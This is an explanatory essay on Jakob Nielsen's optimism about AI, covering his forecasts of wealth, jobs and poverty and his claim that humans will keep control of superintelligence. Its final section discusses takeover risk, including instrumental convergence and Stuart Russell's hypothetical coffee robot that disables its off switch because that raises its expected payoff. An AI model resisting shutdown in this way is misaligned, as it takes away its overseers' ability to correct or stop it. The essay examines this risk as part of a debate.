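# Jakob Nielsen's optimism about AI and his view of its risks

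## Who Jakob Nielsen is, and why he expects AI to make the world richer

Jakob Nielsen, born in Copenhagen in 1957, is a computer scientist who helped found the study of usability, or how easily ordinary people can learn and use a computer system. Since 2023 he has written mainly about artificial intelligence. He expects AI to make the world about ten times richer within twenty years, with the largest benefits going to the poorest people. He also expects humans to keep their jobs and stay in control of machines far more intelligent than they are.

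Nielsen taught at a Danish university, then moved to Bell Communications Research, a laboratory shared by the American regional telephone companies, and in 1994 to Sun Microsystems. In *43 Years in UX* (2026), a retrospective on his career, he ranks "discount usability" first among his achievements. This method uses simple prototypes, tests with around five users, and many quick rounds of revision. Designers still use his ten usability heuristics, a checklist for judging interfaces that dates from 1994. He and Don Norman founded the research and training firm Nielsen Norman Group in 1998. He left it in 2023 and now publishes through his own site and newsletter, UX Tigers, for people who work in user experience (UX), which means making products easy and pleasant to use. In *Transformative AI Changes the Future of Work and Firms* (2025), he put his subscribers at 25,000.

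Much of his writing on economics appears in short newsletter items, between reviews of image generators and advice on web design. He writes for designers who worry about their careers. He takes the data and most of the theory from economists he names.

### The timetable

Nielsen's expectations about wealth depend on how fast he thinks AI will improve. In *The Decade of AI Super-Acceleration* (2024), he adopts an estimate by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Each year, the computing power supplied by chips slightly more than triples, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same chips. Together, these produce roughly a tenfold gain a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. Between 2019 and 2023, a gain of that size took AI from barely finishing a sentence to the level of a good high-school graduate. Nielsen expects an equal jump to let AI match the best human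 experts by 2027, after which it would do much of the research on AI.

People can measure the growth in computing, but the forecast for 2027 depends on converting computing into years of schooling, which is an analogy. Nielsen also says the pace could slow, because the shift of hundreds of billions of investors' dollars and top engineering talent into AI can happen only once.

Nielsen expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI smarter than any living human, around 2030. In *18 Predictions for 2026*, published that January, he kept this date but moved his forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from about 2027 to about 2035. He expects ASI first because of how he defines the two terms. ASI has to beat every human at existing tasks, while AGI, in a definition he borrows from the AI researcher François Chollet, has to learn new skills efficiently with very little prior experience.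 AGI usually means AI that matches humans across tasks, which would put it before ASI.

In *2026 AI and UX Predictions*, Nielsen graded his 18 forecasts halfway through the year, with 50% meaning on schedule. He gave "AGI: No" 48% because he thought it entirely true so far but took off two points for disagreement from some experts. The average was 63%, and he concluded that he had been too timid. The grades don't measure accuracy, because Nielsen graded the forecasts himself and the maximum differs from one to the next. He capped the AGI forecast at about half because the year was only half over, while one about a worsening shortage of computing power reached 88%. His misses are more informative. He failed to foresee four large developments, including a US order restricting foreigners' access to leading models. In all four, a government, a company or a rival bloc had taken control of who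 could use AI. He wrote that forecasting capability is the easy half of the job.

None of this changed the main date. Nielsen's *UX Roundup* of July 31, 2026 still has superintelligence arriving around 2030.

### Income and happiness

Nielsen makes his fullest case on wealth in his *UX Roundup* of January 2025. It begins with a chart of 133 countries in 2022, which plots how happy people say they are, on a ten-point scale, against income per head, adjusted for local prices. The income axis is logarithmic, so each step along it multiplies income by the same factor. The correlation is 0.83, which means average income predicts 69% of the variation in happiness between countries.

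Nielsen infers from the slope of the line that doubling income adds about half a point to happiness. The gain is about 0.5 × log₂ of the factor by which income grows. An extra $1,000 a year doubles the income of a person in Congo or Malawi and should add that half point. A person on $100,000 would hardly notice it and would need another $100,000 for the same effect. Nielsen then turns to productivity, the only thing that makes countries richer in the long run. If output per hour rises 5% a year, income doubles in 15 years and people gain a full point in 30. Rich countries have not managed 5% in recent decades, but he thinks AI will bring such rates back.

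Nielsen's argument is weak where it moves from a comparison between countries to a change within one. Rich countries also tend to have longer lives, more honest officials and freer politics, and any of these may make people happier without the money. Nielsen credits income with 69% of the variation and leaves 31% to other causes such as culture and political freedom, but a squared correlation can't divide up causes like that, because the 69% also includes effects of whatever tends to accompany wealth.

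Economists have argued over this since 1974, when Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, yet average happiness in the United States had not risen with postwar incomes. One explanation is that people judge their income against their neighbours', so they feel no better off when everyone's income doubles. In 2008, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers used data from many more countries to show that happiness does tend to rise as a country grows richer, at roughly the rate that comparing rich and poor countries would suggest, though the United States remained an exception. This evidence supports Nielsen's rule fairly well for poor countries, where more money buys food and medicine, but less well for the United States, where many of his readers live.

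The rule also can't hold indefinitely, because the happiness scale stops at ten. The happiest countries average a little under eight points. If the rule held, a tenfold rise in income would put them near nine and a half, and a hundredfold rise would put them past ten.

### Tenfold in twenty years

Nielsen offers his growth forecast as a correction to more optimistic ones. Some AI enthusiasts predict that living standards will rise a hundredfold in 10 to 20 years, because intelligence will cost almost nothing, thousands of AI researchers will work on every scientific question, and robots will make physical goods cheap. Nielsen agrees that AI will have these effects, but he expects living standards to double in the first decade and perhaps rise fivefold in the second, because companies change more slowly than technology. In Dovetail's *From heuristics to AI* (2025), he told an interviewer that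 design teams, his own field, could produce ten times more within ten years, a much larger gain than he expects in living standards over the same period.

Converting the multiples to annual rates shows how much he is asking for. The last column applies his half-point rule.

| | Rise in income | Years | Growth per year | Points of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen, first decade | 2× | 10 | 7% | 0.5 |
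| Nielsen, second decade | 5× | 10 | 17% | 1.2 |
| Nielsen, both decades | 10× | 20 | 12% | 1.7 |
| The enthusiasts' claim | 100× | 20 | 26% | 3.3 |
| Britain, about 1665 to 2019 | 20× | 354 | 0.8% | 2.2 |

Nielsen himself cites Britain as proof that growth on this scale has happened before. He also points to gaps between countries today. Europeans are about six times as rich as Indians, and Singaporeans about a hundred times as rich as the Congolese, so a tenfold or even a hundredfold gain is easy to picture. These comparisons answer people who call such wealth unimaginable, but they do little to show that any country can reach it in twenty years. India can grow fast by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere, as China did when its income per head grew by 8 or 9% a year for three decades. The United States has no country ten times richer to copy, so its growth would have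 to come from new inventions. That is why the forecast depends so heavily on AI that does research.

Nielsen himself reports the main objection to that hope, which comes from the economist Benjamin Jones. Research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, and the slowest limits the overall pace. Computers became much faster over half a century, but discovery did not speed up to match. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, removed one obstacle in drug development but not the others. Jones concludes that the share of research tasks AI can take over matters more than how well it does any of them. If a few tasks stay slow, such as running clinical trials or building power stations, 17% a year looks out of reach however capable AI becomes.

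Companies, meanwhile, are changing slowly. In August 2026 Nielsen wrote that AI's technical capabilities "are exploding, but sophisticated use crawls".

Nielsen never promised steady growth, and he expects the real transformation to come after superintelligence arrives and companies rebuild their work around it. But if American incomes grow at an ordinary 2% a year until 2030, they will have to grow by almost 13% a year for the next five years to double on time.

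Other forecasters consider a wider range of outcomes. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) describes three paths that economists at the AI company Anthropic have modelled for the next four years. In one, AI matters about as much as the internet did. In another, its effect resembles the internet and electricity arriving at once, and the most extreme has no precedent. The economists think the next year or two could show which path the economy is on. Nielsen objected in September 2026 that the scenarios "forget the robots". His objection fits his own forecast of a tenfold rise in living standards, which has to include housing and food as well as software.

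All these numbers are totals or averages. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) notes that economists' models range from modest growth to a doubling of output accompanied by a collapse in wages. It considers sharing the gains a harder problem than producing them.

### Why he thinks the poor gain most

Nielsen writes that doubling the standard of living in rich countries would be nice, but AI's most significant benefits will go to the poor. His *UX Roundup* of October 2024 opens with World Bank figures: 690 million people, 8.5% of the world's population, live in extreme poverty (less than $2.15 a day in 2017 dollars), down from 1.8 billion in 2000. Market reforms in China and India produced the largest gains, and almost all the remaining extreme poverty is in sub-Saharan Africa, where growth has been weak. Nielsen gives this as one reason he is "so aggressive in promoting fast buildout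 of AI".

His happiness rule supports only part of that. Under the rule, a given sum of money adds far more happiness for a poor person than for a rich one, but a given percentage increase in income adds the same amount for both. If AI multiplies every income by ten, a farmer in Malawi and a banker in Zurich each gain 1.7 points. For the poor to gain most, their incomes have to grow faster than everyone else's, or they have to receive benefits that income doesn't measure. Nielsen relies on schooling and medicine for this.

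In *AI Optimism* (2024), Nielsen predicts that AI will give a decent education to about 350 million children in extreme poverty who don't go to school or go to schools where the teachers are absent most days. A family living on less than $3 a day can't pay $2 a day per child for a private school. An AI tutor would cost far less, and the children would grow up able to hold well-paid jobs if such jobs still exist, as he believes they will.

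Nielsen's prediction is about children who have no teacher, or one who rarely comes. For it to come true, the tutoring software would have to hold their attention and detect when they are lost, with no adult in the room.

Nielsen describes a small study in which 40 Chinese schoolchildren wrote stories with and without an AI tool. With the tool, the weakest third improved by 0.81 points on a five-point scale and the strongest third lost 0.29, probably because the tool forced its suggestions on children who didn't need them. The gain for the weakest pupils fits his prediction, but the raters scored stories written with the tool's help, so the scores don't show whether the children learned to write better. Nielsen's summaries have become more conditional since 2024. In July 2026 he wrote that AI "used right" increased learning in Africa, and in August he added that it "hurts education when used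 wrong".

### Doctors, prices and GDP

A poor town may have a few overworked doctors and no specialists. Nielsen expects AI to supply the missing medical judgment cheaply, because the price of a given amount of effective computing falls about 100-fold every two years. By contrast, no specialist earning $500,000 in America will agree to work in Africa for $5,000 two years later. Poor countries might wait two to four years longer than rich ones for AI medical care.

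As evidence of the quality of AI diagnosis, Nielsen cites a study by Ethan Goh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, in which 50 American doctors diagnosed six written cases. Doctors using ordinary references scored 74% and doctors using GPT-4 scored 76%, a difference that could be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nielsen concludes that doctors undervalue AI. But somebody had already examined these patients and recorded what mattered. In a village clinic with nobody to do that, the AI would have much less to work with. Patients who are correctly diagnosed also still need the drug or the operation, which Nielsen passes over when he writes that "millions of people will be cured".

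He adds that success here would look bad in the statistics, because GDP adds up what buyers pay. If a villager used to pay a general doctor $20 and now gets a better diagnosis from an AI for 20 cents, her health improves but recorded spending on medicine falls by $19.80. GDP leaves out consumer surplus, the gap between what something is worth to a buyer and what she pays for it. Nielsen is right, except that spending wouldn't fall for the patients he cares most about, who could never afford the specialist or the journey of several days to the capital. Their 20 cents would raise GDP very slightly, but GDP would still miss nearly all of the benefit.

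This complicates his larger argument, because both the happiness rule and the historical comparisons behind the tenfold forecast use GDP per head. If GDP does not capture the greatest benefits in Africa, no one can confirm or refute them from growth figures, and anyone checking Nielsen's prediction in 2045 would also have to look at child mortality and test scores.

### Access and the paying divide

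None of this can happen until AI reaches people. In *UX in Africa* (2023), Nielsen interviewed two designers, Katherine Igiezele from Nigeria and Abel Fikreyohanes Tegafaw from Ethiopia, who described the obstacles from experience. Internet access is patchy, and most people in the Ethiopian countryside carry simple phones without apps. Nigeria has more than 500 languages and Ethiopia more than 100. Nielsen quoted official estimates that 31% of Nigerians and 48% of Ethiopians can't read. Both designers thought spoken interfaces could help people who can't read, but the software has to work in the user's language, and DeWitt Prat (2024) found that most African languages get little or no support from widely available tools.

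The interview also contains the best precedent for optimism, M-PESA, a service for sending money by phone that had more than 55 million users in eight African countries, from poor farmers to the wealthy. Many Africans reach phone services like it by dialling short numeric codes, which people who can't read learn by heart. A technology can spread quickly among the poor when its makers design for the phones people already own. Nielsen noted in 2025 that entry-level employees in poor and middle-income countries use AI heavily, but people with an employer and a computer are seldom the ones living on $2 a day. *Mapping Poverty Challenges to AI-driven Solutions*, a white paper that describes the same benefits for schools and clinics that Nielsen hopes for, lists widening social and economic gaps among the risks of using AI against poverty.

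Nielsen has a similar worry for a different reason. In his January 2026 predictions, he called the democratization of AI a myth. About 10% of users pay, some of them around $200 a month for the strongest models. The other 90% use free versions that fail more often, so they never learn what the better models can do. A $200 monthly subscription costs $2,400 a year, more than twice the roughly $1,000 that a person at the extreme poverty line lives on.

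By July, Nielsen scored this forecast at 83%, well ahead of schedule. He recalled that the "digital divide" of the 1990s had never worried him much because computers kept getting cheaper. He now thinks AI may be different, because the best models run on scarce computing power and are getting more expensive, even as free models improve.

He has not reconciled this with his 2024 claim that falling prices will bring AI to the poor. The two are partly compatible, because a clinic in Malawi doesn't need the newest model if a three-year-old one diagnoses malaria well, and the older model keeps getting cheaper. But when people compete for jobs or customers, what their rivals use matters more, so the divide could leave poor countries further behind even as their health and schooling improve. Money may not be the only barrier. After the US order on foreign access, Nielsen wrote that the two-tier world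 had gained a third tier, which depends on a user's passport.

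## Why Nielsen says AI will not cause mass unemployment

In *The AI Revolution Won't Cause Mass Unemployment* (2023), Nielsen accepts that AI will destroy jobs on a huge scale. He cited a Goldman Sachs figure of 300 million worldwide and thought half a billion possible by 2030. But he denies that lost jobs lead to lasting unemployment. He argues that people who expect this assume the world needs a set amount of work, so that if each worker produces twice as much, half of all workers become surplus. He calls this the fixed-work fallacy. Economists know it as the lump of labour fallacy, and nearly all of them agree that the reasoning is wrong.

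### Unlimited wants and 10,000 years of history

Nielsen thinks that human wants have no limit and that each new want creates demand for somebody's labour. He imagines a poor farming family north of Copenhagen in 1600. Asked what else they would like, they might have named an extra pig, but they couldn't have asked for a train ticket to the city or a design degree for their daughter, because neither existed. People today buy many things that family never imagined, and future generations will buy things nobody can name now.

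That last step is doubtful. A want creates demand for whatever can satisfy it most cheaply, and until now that has nearly always included people. In the 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and some 3 million by 1960, even though demand for transport and farm power kept rising. The comparison is inexact because people, unlike horses, vote and own property, but it shows that demand for goods can grow while demand for a particular kind of labour collapses.

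Nielsen argues from history that AI won't cause mass unemployment. A hunter-gatherer could find 2,000 to 4,000 calories a day, while an early farmer could grow 5,000 to 10,000, a gain of 150%. If the amount of work were fixed, farming should have left 60% of the Stone Age population unemployed. American farms employed 41% of the workforce in 1900 and employ 2% today, yet the other 98% aren't out of work. Nielsen argues that a pattern that has held for 10,000 years will probably hold for the next 100, and he warns readers to be wary of anyone who says that this time is different.

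The past ten thousand years contain only two transitions of this size, and the first, from hunting to farming, is poor evidence for Nielsen's argument. Early farmers used much of their extra food to raise more children, so farming did not free most of the workforce to satisfy new wants. The move from farming to industry fits his argument better, though many workers at the time gained little. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per British worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. After both transitions, people were still better than any tool at thinking, but Nielsen expects AI to overtake them at it around 2030.

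### Speed and retraining

Nielsen concedes that AI will displace workers faster than earlier technologies did. An occupation used to take 40 years or more to disappear, long enough for most of its workers to retire. He expects most companies in rich countries to finish adopting AI in about ten years, which means many people will lose their jobs before they have prepared for new ones. Anthropic's economists also treat the speed of adoption as decisive. One of them, Anton Korinek, points out in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Fast adoption would disrupt more jobs, but also produce faster growth and more tax revenue to support the people who lose out.

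Nielsen's remedy is to retrain workers with AI. Beginners become competent at a new job much faster with an AI tool than without one, and AI could give hundreds of millions of redundant workers the private tuition that only rich families could afford. In 2023 he urged developers to start building retraining courses at once, because their first attempts would fail. A year later he regretted that this didn't seem to be a priority.

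Another difficulty, which appears in his later work, is that skill becomes less valuable when a tool makes a job quick to learn, because more people can do it. In July 2026 Nielsen wrote about 2.26 million freelance contracts. In the categories of work most exposed to AI, employers now give 7.8% less weight to a freelancer's skills and experience than before ChatGPT, and 1.1% more to price. He concluded that competence had become a commodity. Workers who retrain with AI would have to sell their new skills in that market.

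### The postwar record

In 2024 Nielsen added evidence from the economist Michael Strain, who doubted that ancient history would persuade anyone and used American data since the Second World War. In Nielsen's retelling, manufacturing's share of the workforce fell from 38% to 8%, yet unemployment stayed between 4% and 10% except during Covid. (It also reached 10.8% in late 1982, which hardly affects the argument.) The share of households earning between $35,000 and $100,000, adjusted for inflation, fell from 55% in 1967 to 39% in 2022, mostly because people got richer. The share earning more than $100,000 grew from 13% to 37%, and the share earning less than $35,000 fell from 32% to 23%.

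This is good evidence that an economy can replace factory work without mass unemployment, but it leaves out some of the losses. The unemployment rate counts only people looking for work. The share of American men aged 25 to 54 who have a job or are looking for one has fallen from about 97% in the 1950s to about 89%. Household incomes rose partly because many more wives took paid jobs. The economist Bryan Seegmiller describes in Kellogg Insight's *The AI Tidal Wave Doesn’t Have to Drown Workers* how robots and software hit mid-wage occupations hard in the late twentieth century.

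Later events have also weakened Strain's example of bank tellers. The United States had 500,000 tellers in 1990. Over the next 20 years, the number of cash machines rose from 100,000 to 400,000, and the number of tellers rose to 600,000. Cash machines made a branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, where tellers spent less time counting notes and more time helping customers. But after 2010, customers moved their banking to their phones and had much less need to visit a bank, so banks closed branches. By 2022, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 360,000 tellers and expected a further decline.

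Nielsen also points out that 400,000 Americans worked as telephone switchboard operators in the 1940s. Almost none do now, and he notes that their grandchildren have much better jobs. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied what happened to operators as telephone companies automated their exchanges between 1920 and 1940. Young women who would once have become operators found other work, much of it in offices and services. But the existing operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in worse-paid work, or not working, ten years later. Nielsen is right that mass unemployment did not follow, but the new jobs largely went to people other than the operators who were displaced.

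His most encouraging figure is that 60% of American jobs in 2018 were in categories that did not exist in 1940. David Autor and colleagues, who produced this figure, also found that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly since about 1980 than before, while the technologies that create new work have not become more powerful.

### Clever people and clever machines

All this evidence concerns machines less intelligent than their users. In January 2025 Nielsen addressed superintelligence with an argument from the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok. The workforce contained about 300 million people of above-average intelligence in 1800 and contains about 1.8 billion now. If clever workers made others unemployable, the extra 1.5 billion should have put everyone with an IQ below 100 out of a job. Instead, the clever workers moved into new and better occupations. People of below-average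 intelligence still have jobs, which pay far more than in 1900 because clever people's inventions make everyone's labour more valuable.

But half of all people are below average by definition, so their number also grew by about 1.5 billion, and the balance between the two groups stayed the same. Tabarrok's comparison is strong evidence against the fixed-work fallacy, because there was work for three billion more people. It is much weaker evidence of what happens when only the above-average group grows.

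A surgeon who is good at carpentry still hires a carpenter, because time she spends making shelves is time she can't spend operating. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it means the carpenter will always have something to sell, though perhaps not at a price he can live on. If a robot can do an hour of his work for 50 cents, few customers will pay him more than that.

### Demand multiplied by labour

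In all his employment forecasts, Nielsen calculates the change in the number of jobs by multiplying the growth in output by the share of the old labour that each unit of output still needs. In *Peak Programmer ≠ Peak UX* (2024), he expected programmers to become ten times as productive by 2034 and the world to want ten times as much software, which would leave the number of programmers unchanged. Designers and user researchers would become only three times as productive, so the world would need about three times as many. In January 2025, he forecast that by 2040 AI would do 75% of design tasks and customers would buy 20 times as much good design.

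| Nielsen's forecast | Growth in output | Labour needed per unit | Jobs compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, 2034 | 10× | 1/10 | 1× |
| Designers and user researchers, 2034 | 10× | 1/3 | 3.3× |
| Designers, 2040 | 20× | 1/4 | 5× |
| The whole economy, 2045 | 10× | 1/100 | 0.1× |

The outcome for designers depends on how fast demand grows, and Nielsen doesn't derive the figure of 20. He calls good design a luxury that people buy more of as they get richer. But if the world had five times as many designers and their pay kept up with everyone else's, designers would earn about five times their current share of all income.

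The amount of human labour still needed is also uncertain. In *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?* (November 2026), Nielsen expects AI to outperform people by 2030 at every design task with a checkable result. People would only decide what is worth doing and persuade their colleagues to support it. If those two tasks take up 5% of a designer's week today, demand would have to grow to 20 times its current level to keep the number of designers steady.

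### A tenth of today's workforce

The forecast for the whole economy comes from Nielsen's September 2025 article on transformative AI, which means AI that raises productivity at least five times faster than before. He drew on a workshop of economists and added his own estimate that by 2045 a company of ten people will do what now takes 10,000. He reaches this figure by multiplying three tenfold gains, which come from redesigning work around AI, using small teams that do away with most managers and meetings, and buying in everything except a company's core work. The third gain is possible in his view because AI agents make it almost free to find, hire and monitor outside suppliers. He follows the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that companies exist because searching and bargaining make it too expensive to buy everything on the market.

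Outsourcing moves workers to other companies without reducing the total, so Nielsen counts only the other two gains for the economy as a whole. With those gains, the economy would need 1% of today's workforce to produce today's output. He expects output to grow tenfold, so it would then need 10%. In the United States, where about 160 million people have jobs, that would be 16 million workers.

This result conflicts with his earlier argument. In 2024 he wrote that if a product needs only a tenth of its old staff, the other nine-tenths will build nine more products. The 2025 calculation already includes those extra products, because the economy has grown tenfold, and 90% of workers are still surplus. Nielsen can't use the fixed-work fallacy again to argue that these workers will find jobs, because he would be counting the same growth twice.

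New kinds of work could employ them, but only if that work needed far more labour per unit of output than the rest of the economy. If the other 90% took jobs that AI couldn't speed up at all, such as keeping old people company or coaching children's football, they would produce 90% of today's output at today's prices, which is 9% of an economy ten times as large. Full employment is therefore compatible with Nielsen's growth forecast if people want enough services from other people, rather than just more goods, and will pay a living wage for those services.

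Nielsen himself is doubtful, and in the same article he finds it hard to imagine any job in 2045 that humans will do better than AI. He also describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Computers take over all the work that growth depends on, and people keep some of the rest, such as work in the arts and hospitality. People's wages stay above zero but never exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace them. Because output keeps growing without their work, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Whether people would then be poor depends on who owns the computers and how governments share the proceeds.

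The losses would also fall unevenly before then. Nielsen cites research by Manning and Aguirre, who found that many workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as programmers, have savings and skills they can use elsewhere. But 7.2 million Americans, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are both highly exposed and badly placed to adapt.

Nielsen ends the article by advising designers over 60 to try to keep their jobs until they retire, and those under 35 to consider founding an AI company. He tells everyone in between "you're doomed", because they have too many commitments to found a company and too long to wait for retirement. He says they can still save themselves by learning to work with AI now, but he expects most won't and will probably be unemployed after 2030. Thirteen months earlier he had told the same readers, "Stop worrying; it'll be fine." Mass unemployment among experienced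 designers could coincide with a fivefold rise in design jobs only if the new jobs went to other people, as they did when telephone exchanges became automatic.

### Jobs in 2026

Beginners seem to have been affected first. Nielsen noted job losses among juniors in April 2026, and in July he reported that junior jobs in user research were becoming scarce. Brian Utesch, who leads user research at Cisco IT, had analysed 1,593 job postings from that summer and found that two-thirds were for senior staff and only 10% welcomed people early in their careers. Figures from a single summer don't show whether junior jobs have become scarcer. In September Nielsen cited data covering a longer period, from a Revelio Labs study of 75 million technology postings. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the average experience that employers requested rose from 4.62 to 4.85 years, an increase of less than three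 months.

AI does offer employers a cheap substitute for beginners. In August Nielsen reported a test in which AI agents reached 64% of human quality on entry-level office work for 3% to 26% of the cost. In its June policy framework, Anthropic also notes weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI. This is a problem for Nielsen's retraining plan, because he thinks people learn judgment and persuasion by dealing with real consequences at work. If employers stop hiring beginners, AI tutoring can't give them that experience.

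Evidence on the whole workforce supports him better. In September he wrote that more people had gained jobs because of AI than had lost them. In a survey reported in *ChatGPT said you’d lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026), 3% had lost a job to AI and 6% had gained one. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sees no material rise in American unemployment from AI, according to *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

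Businesses have also made fewer cuts than they expected. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32% of respondents to the company's 2025 survey had expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. However, Nielsen had allowed ten years for adoption, and 39% now expect cuts in the next year.

Surveys of workers about lost jobs also miss people employers never hired. If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, entry-level employment can fall without anyone reporting a job lost to AI.

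### Anthropic's scenarios and the missing robots

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three economic paths that Nielsen criticised in September. In its model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work, and displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and about a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% a year, cognitive employment falls by more than a fifth, and unemployment reaches 11.9%, higher than at any time since the Second World War except during Covid. The economists present these as possibilities and don't estimate how likely each is.

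Axios points out that the strongest growth comes with the greatest disruption for white-collar workers. Nielsen expects similarly fast growth in the 2030s and 2040s without mass unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI creates almost no new cognitive tasks to replace those it takes over, whereas Nielsen's case depends on new tasks appearing. The economists choose this assumption in advance, so their model can't be used to determine which is right.

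Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030* explains that the model also leaves out both changes in consumer demand and robots that could do much of today's physical work. Changes in demand could help Nielsen's case if richer consumers spent more on services from other people. Nielsen complained about the absence of robots, but they would probably make his claim about jobs harder to defend, even as they raised growth. Office workers who lose their jobs in the model can still look for physical work, and capable robots would compete with them for it.

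## Nielsen's argument that humans will control superintelligence

Nielsen's forecasts about wealth and jobs assume that people will still decide what AI does once it is far cleverer than they are. He defends this assumption in the opening item of his *UX Roundup* of 29 June 2026. He asks how humans, "stupid as we are", could control a machine that does everything better than the most talented person alive, and answers that the machine won't want to be in charge.

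### The lion tamer

Nielsen begins by comparing people with lions, which are much stronger and could eat anyone they meet. Tourists on safari are safe in their cars because a lion doesn't realize there is something edible inside. Circus tamers could even make lions jump through hoops. In both cases, people win because they are more intelligent. Nielsen admits that the analogy fails if taken literally, because superintelligence will be more intelligent than people.

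He keeps the idea that the weaker side can stay in control if it has something the stronger side lacks. Against ASI, he thinks, that something is being an animal. It would be no help against a lion, which also wants to eat, dominate and procreate, but AI has no such wants. His reasoning has five steps:

1. Around 2030, AI will surpass humans at everything.
2. The drive to dominate, persist and reproduce comes from evolution.
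3. Engineers designed AI. It did not evolve, so it has no desires.
4. Something that has no desires does what people tell it to do.
5. Humans therefore keep agency, which means deciding what AI should do.

Some researchers doubt that AI will surpass people at everything so soon, but if they are right, control should be easier. The larger problem is that Nielsen moves from a narrow claim to a broad one. In the text he writes that AI has no "evolutionary desires", which is nearly true by definition, but in a picture caption he writes that AI "has no desires, so it will do what it is told". The broad claim doesn't follow from the narrow one, because a machine could get goals from somewhere other than evolution. Nor would a lack of desires make a machine obedient. To carry out an instruction, it has to steer towards some outcomes and away from others, which is usually all that critics mean by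 an AI's goals.

### From three human roles to two

Nielsen used to think that three kinds of work would remain human. In *Use the AI Transition Period to Transition Your Career*, Nielsen (2025) named agency, judgment and persuasion. A person with agency starts things without waiting for orders. Judgment is choosing among results, such as picking which of ten AI-produced versions of a screen to ship. Persuasion is getting other people to accept the choice. The next month, he called agency the number-one career skill for the AI age.

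By June 2026 he had dropped judgment from the list. He now expects AI to make better choices than people by 2030, because it will know more about what works and what makes money. He keeps agency and persuasion on the list because he thinks both are rooted in being an animal.

Losing judgment weakens agency more than Nielsen allows. A hospital director might ask an AI which ward to expand, know that it has been right more often than she has, and approve its choice every time. She still gives the order and could refuse, but studying the AI would be a better way to predict the hospital's plans. Control can shift to an AI in this way without the AI wanting anything, because following good advice gets better results. Nielsen could reply that the director still sets the hospital's purpose, and for broad purposes that seems right. But that leaves most people with little to do. He wrote in 2025 that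 most people don't use their agency and "sit and wait to be told".

His claim about persuasion also needs qualifying. Nielsen accepts that AI already writes more persuasively than humans, but he counts writing as judgment. He uses "persuasion" to mean meeting people and winning them over, which he thinks requires a live body in the room. Physical presence does matter. In 2017 the psychologists Mahdi Roghanizad and Vanessa Bohns had 45 people ask 450 strangers to fill in a survey, using the same script either in person or by email. Asking in person was 34 times as effective as emailing.

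That experiment compared two ways for a human to ask a small favour. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with the chatbot GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months, although the chatbot had no physical presence and communicated only through text. An AI can also persuade people through a human, for example when a manager goes into a board meeting with arguments that the AI prepared for each person there. Nielsen would be right that a human did the persuading, but that human might be little more than a spokesman for the AI.

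### Goals without instincts

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humanity's future with the position of gorillas, whose survival now depends on a cleverer species. Few people ever wanted to dominate gorillas, but loggers and farmers endangered them by taking their forest.

The general form of this worry is instrumental convergence, which Steve Omohundro set out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). An agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and has plenty of resources, so agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a harmless example. It learned chess by playing against itself, using only the rules and the results of its games. It has no instinct to protect its queen, but does so because a queen helps it win.

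In a public debate in 2019, Russell gave the example of a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, there is a probability *q* that someone will switch the robot off before it finishes, and disabling the switch lowers its payoff by *c*. The robot's expected payoff is 1 − *q* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − *c* if it disables it. Disabling the switch is therefore better whenever *q* is greater than *c*, even if the robot has no fear of death. With *q* at 10% and *c* at 0.01, the two payoffs are 0.90 and 0.99. Developers can reverse the result by training the robot to assign a large penalty to disobedience, so the outcome depends on how well that training works.

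Other well-known thinkers have made similar arguments. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made almost the same case as Nielsen in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that AI never had to evolve, so it did not acquire the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate one another. Bostrom agrees that intelligence doesn't bring ambition, since he thinks almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. But the coffee robot has a reason to disable its off switch even without ambition.

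Pinker and LeCun reply that no competent engineer would build such a robot. Pinker argues that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting aims, so a machine clever enough to outwit people would understand that they care about more than getting their coffee. But understanding what people want doesn't guarantee acting on it, as confidence tricksters show. LeCun expects engineers to notice bad behaviour and correct the machine's objective. His reply is better than Pinker's, provided that mistakes show up while they are still small.

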